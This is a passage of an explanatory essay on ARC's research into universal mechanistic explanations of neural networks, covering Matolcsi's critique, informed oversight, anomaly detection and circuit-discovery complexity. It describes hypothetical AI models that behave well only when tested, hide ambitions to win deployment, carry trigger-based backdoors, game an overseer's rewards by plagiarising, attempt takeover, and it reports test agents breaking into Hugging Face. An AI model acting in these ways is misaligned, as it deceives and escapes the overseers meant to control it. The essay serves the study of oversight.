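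By this standard, ARC has not explained the collection. In 2026, Christiano told a reader of *Returning to ARC* that ARC wants an exhaustive, fine-grained understanding but can't yet achieve it "even for the simplest networks". He said explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

The networks of width 256 on which ARC beat sampling by a factor of 10 or more have roughly 200,000 weights with two hidden layers and 330,000 with four, over 130 times as many as any model in AlgZoo, so size is not the main obstacle. In a wide random network, the estimator can use the fact that thousands of small, unrelated effects average out, but a small trained model has few activations, and training has given many of them a specific function. ARC plans to extend its methods to trained networks by following each step of training, but it has not yet made the whole plan work on any trained network.

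## What about facts the network took from its training data?

All language models raise a difficulty that even a complete explanation of every AlgZoo model would not address. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and nobody could deduce the contents of that text from the weights and the rules of arithmetic. The inputs to the AlgZoo models come from a known formula, so everything about those models can in principle be calculated.

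David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, made this problem central to a critique he published after leaving. He had noticed that his colleagues often set their hardest questions aside until someone had dealt with such facts, and he came to think that the project would most likely fail on this problem. Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC, that its answers had become much clearer and easier to prove wrong, though he wasn't sure Matolcsi would find them more comforting.

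### Where to stop explaining

Given the word "Barack", GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The words go together because a man of that name won the American presidential election in 2008, which had economic and political causes that themselves had earlier causes, going back to the Big Bang. The network contains none of this history and has learned only that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Matolcsi calls this pattern an empirical regularity, a fact that the network took from its training data and that its own computation doesn't explain.

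A universal explanation has to take some facts as given, and it's hard to say which. Suppose developers find that a model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. If they may take this as given, as one more regularity from the training data, they have nothing left to explain. But the same description could fit both an honest model and one that behaves well only when it detects a test.

ARC's earlier view of chess made this problem worse, because its researchers expected to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as regularities without an explanation. Christiano later called this scary, because someone who accepts the queen's value without an explanation has no obvious reason not to accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way.

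ARC has dropped that view. Christiano now thinks an explanation must account for everything in a purely computational system, where every part is a known program. When a chess network plays a particular program, the rules of chess and the two programs determine how much a queen is worth. A good explanation should therefore predict how much less likely the network is to win after losing its queen. Christiano gives 96.2% as a made-up figure, and he wants the prediction to be more accurate than an estimate from playing out a batch of games.

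ARC's example of a network with no training set is AlphaZero, which learned to play games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce its weights, so it contains no empirical regularities. This would not be true if it had trained against people, because nobody has a program that simulates a human player. An explanation of that network could include empirical facts taken from records of games, such as how often people recover from losing a queen.

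### Why "the model behaves well" is not a simple fact

For a network trained on text, Christiano looks for the simplest set of facts about the data from which the model's performance follows. He doesn't separate facts that need explaining from facts that don't.

The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny part of the weights can store it. In the surprise accounting described earlier, naming a pair of words from a 50,000-word vocabulary takes about 31 bits. Knowing the pair saves up to 16 bits each time the second word follows the first, so the rule makes up for those 31 bits within two or three occurrences.

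Good behaviour is different, because to make it a fact about the data we would have to suppose that the world produces random prompts but never one on which this particular model would misbehave. Christiano points out that this hypothesis is about as complicated as the model. Suppose it takes a billion bits to describe the model, and the model behaves well on 10,000 test prompts. If we had otherwise given it a 99% chance of behaving well on each prompt, the whole record would contain only about 145 bits of surprise. Adopting the hypothesis would add about a billion bits to our explanation to remove those 145, so we should reject it.

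So the explanation has to derive the good behaviour from simpler facts about the data and from the way the model works. Suppose half of the dog classifier's photographs show dogs, the curve appears in 96% of those and in 4% of the rest, and no photograph has a sticker. The network answers "dog" when it finds the curve or the sticker, so it is right 96% of the time. If one photograph in ten from a new source has a sticker, regardless of what else it shows, and nothing else changes, we can calculate that the accuracy falls to 91.4%. We could not have predicted this fall if we had accepted the 96% accuracy as a brute fact.

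Christiano's argument, however, requires that a hypothesis about the data describe the world without mentioning the network. An estimator already has the network's weights, so if the hypothesis could refer to them, "no prompt on which this network misbehaves" would take only a few words to state, rather than a billion bits. This restriction is natural for text that people wrote before the network existed, but less natural in reinforcement learning, where a model's actions affect its later inputs and a true description of those inputs has to mention the model.

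If a network has memorised the outputs of a random function, no explanation can be simpler than a list of those outputs. Christiano thinks this is harmless, because a misaligned model has to do interesting internal work, such as planning or inference, and behaviour that comes from such work always has a further explanation. Even where he is wrong, a list still helps. If a model has simply memorised that it should misbehave after a certain phrase, a complete list includes that phrase, and an estimator can use it.

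This seems to me the best of Christiano's replies, because it gives a reason for treating the two facts differently. But ARC has not yet tried it on a network.

### Learning about the world from samples

Facts about the data have to come from samples, although ARC doesn't allow a mechanistic estimator to generalise from samples of a network's behaviour. For example, analysing a chatbot's weights couldn't show how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. ARC defends this double standard on the grounds that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, has optimised the network to look good to people and quite possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised the world in that way, except where somebody plants misleading examples in the training data.

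ARC's simplest case is a single number x with a normal distribution whose variance is known and whose average is not. The task is to estimate the average of some function f(x) from T samples of x. Suppose the variance is 1, the true average is 0, and f(x) is 1 when x is above 3, which counts as a failure, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a failure is then 0.00135. With 10,000 samples, we could count the failures, and our typical error would be about 0.00037, more than a quarter of the right answer. We could instead use the samples only to estimate the average of x, then use the normal distribution with that average to calculate the probability that x is above 3. The typical error would then be about 0.00004, or 3% of the right answer.

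The squared error of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but in this example the second method's is nearly 70 times smaller. This advantage depends on x having a normal distribution. If large values are more common than in a normal distribution, the calculation gives the wrong answer however many samples we collect. ARC accepts that it probably needs some prior assumption about the inputs, and suggests that for complicated data this could be a generative network with unknown weights. It also says it has spent very little time on such problems.

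### Could ARC avoid real data?

Jacob Hilton of ARC first answered Matolcsi by defending a more limited goal, which was to develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments well enough to apply it convincingly to neural networks. He thought this would probably be useful for something even if ARC's larger plan changed. But he also counted "the whole minefield of empirical regularities" among the objections that worried him most. Matolcsi replied that even the limited goal requires a way to handle these regularities, at least if the framework is to cover arbitrary networks.

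After talking with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic application can avoid empirical regularities, because any model realistic enough to pose alignment problems will have learned from data about the world.

He and the people he consulted found only one possible exception, which is to define both the inputs and the catastrophe formally and then estimate how often the catastrophe occurs. We could do this with the earlier arrangement, in which one network turns random bits into photographs and passes them to a classifier. Every step is then a known computation. But the first network was trained on real photographs, so anyone who explains the pair also has to explain what that network learned about the world.

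Hilton didn't find the exception compelling either. The explanation would cover only what matters for the formally defined event, not everything that helps the model perform well, so it would no longer be universal. It was also unclear whether even those events could be explained without empirical regularities. People also care about what a model does with real inputs, which a formal substitute may not resemble closely enough.

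### Apples, the Moon and a limited budget

Matolcsi next objects that an explanation might contain too much. In 2025 ARC imagined an algorithm that builds an explanation bit by bit, guided by a score for its quality, and stops after using a set percentage of the model's training compute. It would start with whatever was most important or easiest to explain. ARC hoped that by the time it stopped, it would have covered every part of the behaviour that could hide deception. Deciding what to use that compute on is the capacity allocation problem.

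Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has no theory that connects them. By most ordinary standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. But an algorithm rewarded for finding the connection might use all its available computation to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned, and never reach the deception. The computation needed has no upper limit, because some connections between known facts are far harder to find than the facts themselves.

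Real networks do seem to learn facts without the theory behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million sequences of planetary positions, and it learned to predict orbits accurately. But their tests found little sign that it extrapolates from the quantities that determine motion in Newtonian mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why, describes the network as predicting well without gravitational forces emerging in its internal representations. An explanation of this network that included the law of gravity would therefore be a poor account of what it learned, even though the physics would be correct.

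We can't solve the problem by explaining how a model thinks but not what it believes about the world. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could separate the two, and sometimes the beliefs matter. If a model were waiting for a signal to begin a coup, we would want to know how likely it had learned the signal was. A model's thinking may also have causes that the model doesn't know, as human psychology does, and an algorithm could waste its budget explaining those too.

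Matolcsi concluded that the score would have to reward explaining only what the AI knows. He worried that this treats the AI too much like a person. At the time, ARC was studying small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, and he thought it made no sense to ask what such a network understands.

In the discussion of his post, one commenter argued that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent learns that "Obama" follows "Barack" as a separate fact, but it doesn't need to learn separately that apples fall and that pears fall. This happens without anyone specifying which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule, and a good enough score for explanations should lead to the same choices. The reply was that gradient descent only has to use capacity on what improves performance. A plan to deceive might not improve performance at all, so the score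 would have to favour explanations that include the plan but leave out everything else that is equally useless to the model.

Christiano thinks the budgeted estimators G_m, described earlier, make capacity allocation unnecessary, because the explanation π then has to account for the whole network, and nobody has to choose which phenomena it covers. In the example of the apples and the Moon, both facts fit in the network's weights, so they also fit in an explanation about as long as the weights. The explanation doesn't need to connect the two facts, because the network doesn't connect them and typical questions about the network don't depend on such a connection.

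If such a π exists and an algorithm can find it during training, Matolcsi's problem goes away, but the search becomes more demanding. AlphaZero could learn from millions of games that losing a queen is bad, while ARC's explanation has to account for the same fact mechanistically, without relying on a record of games. ARC is betting that this won't take much more computation than the training did, and Christiano gives that bet a less than even chance. He acknowledges that the changes make ARC's agenda look a lot more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps.

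The point about deception also still partly holds. Because ARC tests π by its average error, an algorithm could omit a mechanism that almost never operates and still get an excellent score. The method of recording structure during training therefore has to ensure that nothing is missing, since a good score doesn't guarantee it.

### Calculators, websites and people

Many AI systems run code, search the internet and talk to people, so their success depends on things outside their weights. ARC's researchers concluded that an explanation should contain as much information about the internet and human nature as the model does, since it can't include everything about them. Matolcsi never understood how to combine this with ARC's other aim of explaining what really happens rather than what the model predicts will happen.

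Suppose a model passes every multiplication to a calculator that gives wrong answers for numbers above a million, and the model never learned about this fault. An explanation limited to what the model learned would predict that all the answers are right. To predict the model's true accuracy, the explanation also has to include the calculator's fault.

Christiano chooses the true accuracy. The explanation should contain facts about the environment, such as the fact that typing an expression into the calculator gives the correct result. An algorithm would learn these facts through prediction, much as an ordinary network does, but it would predict various intermediate quantities instead of the raw data.

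Christiano admits that the problem of capacity allocation returns here, since somebody has to decide which facts about the environment to learn. He would like them to be roughly the facts that the model learned. During training, a model learns whatever reduces its loss, which measures its errors. Christiano therefore argues that if we learn everything about the environment that we need to predict the loss, we will have at least everything the model could have learned.

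This settles what the explanation is about, but the words "at least" still allow Matolcsi's objection. The loss depends on both what the model gets right and what it gets wrong. To predict the errors of the transformer trained on orbits, for example, we need to know where the planets really go, and the best way to work that out may be the law of gravity. The algorithm could then still rediscover Newton's law, this time as part of its description of the world.

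The choice of which intermediate quantities the algorithm predicts also matters. If they include the network's own activations, the algorithm would be learning how the network behaves from samples, which ARC's rule for mechanistic estimates forbids. Christiano says this area has had less attention than the others, though he feels good about it overall.

### Explanations that cite a goal

We explain much of everyday life by what people want. For example, we expect the shop to have food tomorrow because the staff are fairly competent and their job is to fill the shelves. We can expect this without knowing where the bread comes from or which lorry brings it. Matolcsi calls such explanations teleological, and he thinks there is no other way to explain events concisely in a world full of agents. He therefore expects the explanation of an advanced AI system to contain some teleological explanations.

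They can also leave out what an overseer needs to know. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses a version of the earlier burglar and camera example in which several cameras watch a diamond in a vault. Suppose an AI system guards the vault, and we explain why the cameras show a diamond by saying that the guard wants them to and is very competent. This explanation is just as true if the guard sells the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of each camera.

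Matolcsi was unsure how much of an explanation should be allowed to rest on goals. The problem gets worse if the guard builds a second AI system or hires people to help, because we would have to know how they achieve their goals too. Christiano agrees about the second system and adds that the guard would also be unsure of it. ARC doesn't promise that an aligned system will succeed in aligning the systems it builds, but would offer AI systems doing alignment research the same techniques it offers human researchers. This limit is reasonable, but it leaves open how much an explanation may rely on goals.

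Christiano's rule for computational systems goes further and requires π to include the mechanisms by which the guard's network pursues its goal, as with the chess program that stops trying to win. These mechanisms differ between protecting a diamond and photographing one, so an estimator could give different answers for how often the two guards tamper with the cameras. We would first have to define tampering precisely enough to pose the question, and Christiano says his ideas about how to refer to such hidden facts are far from complete.

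The rule doesn't help with shop assistants or with AI systems whose weights belong to another company. A description of their goals may be the only practical explanation, and an overseer who relies on it could miss dishonest methods.

### Which problem comes first

ARC has mostly worked on networks that aren't trained on real data, partly to postpone these questions. Matolcsi was afraid that this would avoid the problems that worried him most. But he said he would be very surprised if a single method could explain networks trained on several different algorithmic tasks, and that this would give him hope that the method could extend to real data. A method that worked for only one such task would impress him much less.

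Hilton saw an argument for working on formal explanation before the problems with real data. He didn't think the problems with real data were harder, and he expected them to become much more concrete once ARC had a working notion of an explanation. Matolcsi had persuaded him that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent, but by ARC's own account it had done little of that by 2026.

Christiano denies that ARC is hiding the difficulty by moving it around. He says ARC could test its ideas about real data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, and that if the project fails, it will probably fail in those settings too. The change of position on chess makes such a failure easier to recognise, because ARC can no longer excuse a poor estimate by calling the missing fact an empirical regularity.

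Matolcsi thought the chance that ARC's ambitious plan would succeed was close to zero, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10–20%. In 2026, Christiano estimated about a 10% chance of achieving a set of goals that includes extending the methods to models trained on real data. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss it constructively.

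## What would a universal explanation do for scalable oversight?

Christiano accepts odds of about one in ten partly because he isn't confident in the alternatives. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before anyone builds broadly superhuman AI. By "break down" he means that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

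He says most alignment researchers adjust training so that models generalise well, build monitoring that would stop a takeover attempt, or look for signs of misalignment. He fears that very capable models may learn to do whatever training rewards, no matter how developers set it up. Monitoring could fail once people can't recognise a harmful action even when somebody points it out. Developers who detect misalignment they can't correct may only be able to slow down, which he expects would delay the problem by months or years rather than decades.

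One reader thought this too optimistic, arguing that no technique now in use has a chance of working on much more capable systems. Christiano counts even routine changes to training tasks as existing methods, and thinks developers could push them much harder. He gives a similar figure for the probability of a takeover, but that estimate is separate from his 20–30% because developers might apply a sound method badly or find a new one in time.

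Recent events show a need for better oversight, but they don't always show a need for explanations. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks a model that tried to take over the US government could be the same kind of system as these agents, only smarter. The reader complained that developers took weeks to notice their models hacking other companies. But people can recognise a break-in from an agent's actions, so closer monitoring might have been enough to catch it sooner.

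Christiano also makes a stronger case for explanations. AI systems already recognise when somebody is evaluating them, so a model with ambitious goals of its own could behave well in every evaluation to get people to deploy it widely. Its test results would look like an aligned model's, and developers could tell the two apart only by learning how they work.

### Rewarding an agent that knows more than its overseer

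Suppose developers train an agent to write original stories, and an overseer scores each one. The agent can copy an excellent story from an obscure book or write a mediocre one of its own. An excellent original is worth 10 points, a mediocre original 6 and a copy −10. The overseer can't search every book, so it estimates a 5% chance that the excellent story is a copy and awards it 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points. The mediocre story gets 6. Even if 5% was accurate for the agent's first stories, these scores will teach it to copy.

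Researchers call this the problem of informed oversight. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, states it formally in its entry *Informed oversight*. An agent B oversees a weaker agent A and gives it the reward B(y) for each action y. B's utility function U measures how good each action is. If B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A can't predict its errors, then A maximises U by maximising its reward. The estimate in the example isn't efficient, because it is 19 points too high and the agent knows why. *Informed oversight* warns that efficiency is difficult to achieve even when B is smarter than A, just as a brilliant critic who hasn't read the obscure book still won't recognise the story.

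Giving a low score to anything the overseer doesn't understand is a hard rule to apply, because every action has some consequences that the overseer understands and some that it doesn't. The rule would also discourage the agent from using knowledge that the overseer lacks, which would put the agent's developers at a disadvantage. If the agent instead explained its choice, the overseer would reward the most convincing explanation, which might not be the honest one.

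Christiano addressed the problem in a companion post to his definition of universality. Write U(a) for how good action a really is, on a scale with fixed limits, and 𝔼₁ for the overseer's expectations. The overseer gives each action the reward 𝔼₁[U(a)]. Assume that the agent always chooses the action with the higher reward. If it chooses a₁ over a₂, we know that 𝔼₁[U(a₁)] is greater than 𝔼₁[U(a₂)]. Call this fact Φ. If the overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's from our standpoint, we can apply the dominance condition to the difference between the two actions:

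𝔼[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] | Φ] > 0

The right side is positive because the overseer rates a₁ higher, so we should also expect a₁ to be better. Learning what the agent believes about the two actions wouldn't change this conclusion.

The argument depends almost entirely on dominance, since developers can choose the reward rule and the last step is arithmetic. But dominance already means that we would adopt the overseer's estimate of any quantity, including this one, so the argument doesn't make a suitable overseer any easier to build. It does establish that the overseer has to know everything the agent knows about how good its actions are, which is less than everything the agent knows. The overseer of the story-writing agent needs to know about the obscure book, but can ignore facts that have no bearing on any story. But nobody can list the relevant facts in advance.

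The overseer may also have a flaw that the agent never thinks about. Suppose a line of thought happens to make the overseer's evaluation go wrong, and training reinforces that line of thought because it leads to high rewards. An overseer that examined the agent's beliefs would find no plan to deceive anyone. The overseer therefore has to understand the training process too, as with Christiano's search for flawed designs.

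One suggestion is to save copies of the model throughout training, find the last one that the overseer can still evaluate reliably, and retrain from there. With 1,000 copies, a search that halves the range each time would need about ten inspections. This works only if the overseer can recognise when its own evaluation has become unreliable, and if reliability doesn't return later in training.

### What happens after training

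The argument also assumes that the agent will keep choosing what the overseer would reward. Christiano considers an agent that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An overseer could know everything the agent believes today and find no intention to do harm, because the agent may not be thinking about RSA-2048 and may have no belief about what it would do if someone factored the number.

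Christiano therefore proposes adding an adversary, a system that looks for situations in which the agent would behave unacceptably. The adversary can't show the agent the factors, because nobody can find them. But it could describe a situation in which the agent sees them, and use interpretability tools to work out what the agent would do. Developers would have to forbid some descriptions, such as "the agent is killing all humans", because no agent could behave acceptably in a situation defined that way.

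Covering all inputs matters for this use. Dominating the agent's current beliefs is enough to score its current action, but a guarantee about its future behaviour also requires the rule that connects the factors to the harm. A universal explanation would contain that rule even if the agent never encountered the factors during training.

### Honesty and competitiveness

Shimi names two benefits of a universal overseer, the first of which is honesty. The overseer knows what a system knows, including what the system doesn't report, so people can learn it by asking the overseer. They don't need separate assurance that the overseer is honest, because *Towards formalizing universality* counts only the overseer's answers as its beliefs. An overseer that knew about the burglar but didn't mention him would fail Christiano's definition.

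The other benefit is competitiveness, which here means performing as well as a system built without regard for safety. Shimi argues that if we can work out why such a system performs well, we can use the same strategy and get the same performance. He calls this strong evidence of competitiveness rather than proof.

The argument is easier to defend if we ask the overseer for its conclusions instead of an explanation of the system's strategy. An overseer can match a heuristic's beliefs without knowing why the heuristic works, as with the test for prime numbers. If a system has good reason to believe that a chess move wins, a universal overseer knows this too, and we can ask it for the move.

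However, the overseer is supposed to be slightly more powerful than the system, so it will usually cost more to run. A practical overseer may also need the system as a hint. Developers would then have to train the potentially unsafe system first, and the overseer would make it safer to use without replacing it. Developers also shouldn't always copy what makes a system successful. For example, the story-writing agent gets high scores by plagiarising, so the overseer's knowledge is useful for showing which part of the strategy to leave out.

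### Why amplification depends on HCH

Christiano believes that the alignment of iterated amplification "largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal". When the human and AI helpers supervise the next model by rewarding it, the informed-oversight argument applies in every round, so together they must know whatever that model knows about its actions.

If even HCH, the ideal limit of this arrangement, couldn't recover some of a model's knowledge, then a human with a few helpers couldn't evaluate actions based on that knowledge in any round.

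The dependence is weaker if the new model only imitates the human and the helpers, because it has no reward to exploit. Developers would no longer need an overseer to score its actions. But they would still need to know what it had learned, because a model could imitate faithfully during training and behave differently afterwards.

HCH could also contain harmful reasoning. In a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, ideas that spread well could take over whether or not they are true, a process Christiano compares to evolution. He proposes using HCH to check transcripts of its own work. For each transcript, HCH would look for the best argument that it is harmful and then decide whether that argument is right. This works only if the checker is universal, because a harmful pattern of reasoning contains information about why its attack would succeed, and the checker must have that information too.

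Suppose a computation turns harmful with probability 0.001, and a check, which needs twice the resources, fails with probability 0.002. A majority vote of three independent checks fails only if at least two of them fail, which has a probability of about 3 × 0.002² = 0.000012. But an input that reliably misleads people could defeat all three checks at once, and the vote would then give little protection.

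### Three uses for a formal explanation

ARC's explanations are meant for an estimator, which does not evaluate whether an action is good. ARC has considered using the explanations for three narrower tasks.

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI system to report what it believes rather than what it expects a person to think. Suppose developers train a network to say whether a diamond is still in a vault, using cases in which people know the answer. The network might learn to report its own belief about the diamond, or it might learn to predict what somebody watching the vault's cameras would conclude. Both methods give the same answers whenever the cameras are reliable, so developers can't tell from the training data which one the network has learned.

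For this one question, an explanation needs to cover only how the network tracks the diamond and how that affects its answer. It can leave out any information the network has about the weather. But someone who asks only about the diamond may never learn that a guard has taken a bribe. Developers who want honest answers to any question they might later think of need something close to a universal explanation.

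Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces a rare and dangerous output. Finding inputs that trigger the output may be infeasible. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a 60-bit cryptographic hash of its input has one particular value. The best known way to find such an input is trial and error, which would take about 10¹⁸ attempts on average. If an explanation identified this mechanism, developers could treat the hash's output as random and calculate a failure probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ without finding an example.

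ARC hopes developers could then select models for which no explanation shows how a catastrophe could happen, even hypothetically. Such an explanation can leave out mechanisms that don't affect catastrophes, but it must cover every input and include mechanisms that almost never operate. ARC tried an early method of this kind on small language models, where the method did better than plain sampling but not better than methods that search for triggering inputs. The hash example shows why ARC doesn't think searching is enough, but the language model experiment gave no evidence that explanations work better than searching on real models.

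Mechanistic anomaly detection means noticing when a network produces its usual output for an unusual reason. Developers first collect cases they trust, such as days on which somebody opened the vault and checked that the diamond was there. They then look for an explanation of why the network predicts a diamond on every camera in those cases. For example, a single activation might represent the diamond and determine all the predictions. On a new day, they test whether that explanation still accounts for the network's predictions. If the network predicts a diamond on each camera because it has detected a photograph in front of each lens, the cause is new, and somebody should open the vault.

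A universal explanation could even make this task harder. Suppose the dog classifier's trusted photographs contain no stickers. An explanation of its labels on those photographs includes only the curve, so it can't account for the label "dog" on the teapot, and the detector raises an alarm. A universal explanation also includes the sticker, so it accounts for the teapot's label. To raise the alarm, developers would have to check which mechanisms were active in the trusted photographs and whether a different one is active now. A narrower explanation makes that distinction from the start, provided the trusted photographs are free of tampering.

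Unfamiliar causes are often harmless too. If 1% of ordinary days look unfamiliar, for instance because someone has changed the lighting, and a thief tampers with the cameras on one day in 10,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real case of tampering.

### Training on the estimates

An explanation would have to do more for ARC's larger plan than for any of these tasks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano proposes using explanations to predict how a model will behave outside its training data, then using those predictions to define a better loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

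Suppose one dog classifier responds to stickers and another doesn't. Both are right on 96% of the training photographs, none of which has a sticker, so they score equally well on an ordinary loss function. An estimator could use an explanation of each classifier to predict its accuracy on a source in which one photograph in ten has a sticker. It would predict 91.4% for the first and 96% for the second. Training could then favour the second classifier without using any photographs with stickers.

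Christiano distinguishes ARC's method from adjusting the training process and hoping that the model generalises well. He thinks the method would probably work even if every competitive form of training produced models that simply try to get high rewards. The loss function would depend on what those models would do in situations that developers can't reproduce in the laboratory.

A reader asked why a model wouldn't learn to fool the explanation. Christiano replied that a model can make its behaviour look right on the training data, but that a mechanistic loss function can also penalise the reasoning that would lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. He would still test any such method against a model that was trying to get a low loss so that it could take over later.

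His reply depends on the explanation being complete. Once developers train on the estimates, any mechanism the explanation leaves out can grow without affecting the loss, and training may favour it if it helps elsewhere. A gap that does little harm in an occasional inspection could become serious over millions of training steps. The case for needing a universal explanation is stronger here than for the other uses considered.

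### What an estimator could reveal about a takeover

If a chess program stopped trying to win, an estimator would give it a lower chance of winning, but the estimate wouldn't describe the program's intentions or explain how chess works. Someone who supplied the rules could get a better estimate than sampling gives of how often the program tries to make an illegal move, and could more easily find positions where it does. Christiano adds that this might take some extra chess-specific work.

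He expects an attempted takeover to show up in a similar way. People could use the estimator to get the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That probability should rise sharply when a model begins trying to take over, even though the estimator would have no concept of a takeover. People could in principle investigate the incident themselves, but they couldn't investigate everything a model does.

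The question fails if the takeover would also deceive the investigators. Christiano suggests asking what they would find if they shut down every AI system and investigated at the most revealing moment. He thinks reliable answers to questions like this would provide most of what people want from alignment, and that getting them would require solving alignment's core difficulties. But he calls the approach "far from bulletproof", since some deceptions might go undetected even then.

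### Does anything in the network show what matters?

Another reader of *Returning to ARC* doubted that even a perfect explanation would reveal whether a model is aligned. Whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on that person, the situation and what happens afterwards. An employee who follows a manager's instruction literally might be helpful or negligent, depending on the instruction's purpose and whether the manager was mistaken. There are endless ways to simplify a computation, each keeping different distinctions, and nothing inside the computation shows which distinctions people care about.

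This objection is right about what a network contains. The dog classifier's weights determine that r registers indoor scenes, but not whether anyone should object to the network using that information. However, the objection is also a reason to want a universal explanation, because if nothing in the network marks what matters, nobody can safely decide in advance what to leave out. A complete explanation lets people choose their questions later, when they know more about what they want.

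Somebody still has to choose the questions. Christiano's universal overseer could be a group of people, who would judge for themselves whether the employee had served the manager well. They might judge badly, but they wouldn't need a formal definition of good service. ARC's estimator requires a precisely defined question, so somebody would have to write a program that expresses the manager's intentions.

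The reader accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system used data without permission, concealed information, or took an irreversible action without asking. Developers could probably define enough such properties to catch many attempts to escape their control. They would find it much harder to define what is wrong with a system that respects every permission but still serves its users badly.

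Even a simple object can be hard to refer to. Christiano would like to define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. But the diamond and its image may fit those observations equally well, as Alice's mood and her smile may. The definition has to pick out the diamond before anyone puts a photograph of it in front of the camera.

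## How does this differ from a formally specified complexity problem?

Adam Shimi calls universality an open theory problem, meaning one that asks for a definition or theory that fits a set of intuitions, and contrasts it with questions such as P versus NP. No theorem could give us the right definition of "a diamond in the vault", because a proof can't begin until its terms are defined, and he thinks the same is true of universality.

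P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, it may take a very long time to find out whether 1,000 points can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a proposed colouring is quick. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

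A proof either way would settle that question, even if nobody liked the answer or had a use for it. Until then, mathematicians can make progress by solving restricted versions of it or by proving that certain methods can't work. If a proposed proof is wrong, people can usually agree on which step fails.

No proof could establish that a definition of universality is right. Whoever proposes one has to show that it fits our judgements about which overseers are missing something, and that it is useful for a purpose such as rewarding an agent safely. Progress often comes from a counterexample. Christiano rejected one reader's condition because it ruled out an overseer that had all of the computation's knowledge. ARC rejected its first version of the matching sampling principle because an explanation could simply contain the answer. Neither proposal contained a mathematical mistake. A definition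 with no counterexamples could still fail, for instance if people could never build an overseer that satisfied it.

### Turing's definition of "computable"

In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method of deciding whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. Mathematicians could have recognised such a method without a definition of "method", but they needed a definition to prove that none exists.

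Alan Turing did this in 1936 by analysing how a person calculates on paper. The person uses a finite set of symbols, sees only a few at a time, and has a finite number of possible states of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the person writes next. Turing described a simple machine with the same limits and defined "computable" as whatever such a machine can compute. With this definition, he proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. From this he deduced that the method Hilbert and Ackermann sought doesn't exist.

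Turing could not prove that his definition captures everything people mean by "computable". Mathematicians accept it partly because his analysis is convincing, and partly because Alonzo Church's very different definition turned out to cover the same functions. The exact problems of complexity theory, such as P versus NP, came later and depend on a definition of this kind.

The search for universal explanations is similar. People might recognise a good explanation of a network without defining "explanation", but they would need a definition to prove that some network has no explanation. The two main definitions are epistemic dominance and the matching sampling principle. Neither implies the other, so they have not yet converged as Turing's and Church's definitions of computability did. Turing's success is also a selectively chosen example, since philosophers have tried to define knowledge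 for far longer and still disagree.

### The smallest circuit that gives the right answer

Researchers can avoid the search for a definition by choosing an exact question about explanations and working out how hard it is to answer. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) did this for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They define a circuit as a set of a network's neurons that runs without the others. One of their problems is to take a multilayer perceptron, an input x and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on x. In a "global" version, the circuit must match the network on every input.

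A network with 100 neurons has about 17 trillion possible circuits of ten neurons. Checking a proposed circuit on x takes only one run, so the decision version of the local problem is in NP. Adolfi and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. They found that the global problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that researchers believe is harder. Its questions have the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs match?", so even checking a proposed circuit can be hard.

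Restricting the problem to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit as close to the smallest size as we like, either. The local problem does become easy if we ask only for a circuit that works and includes at least one neuron whose removal would break it. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. They suggest that a popular automated method, which removes one component at a time, tends to find quasi-minimal circuits. This would help explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

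Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has six components:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | 0 |

The network outputs 1 when an odd number of the components are 1. The contributions of v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do those of v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂. If we remove components one at a time, we can drop v₆, but removing any of the other five changes the output for some input. The method therefore stops with five components, although v₁ alone would be enough.

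The smallest circuit, v₁, is also the least informative about this network. It reproduces every output but omits that the network reads x₁ and compares the two bits. A universal explanation would have to include both facts, so perfectly solving the problem of finding the smallest circuit would take us further from such an explanation.

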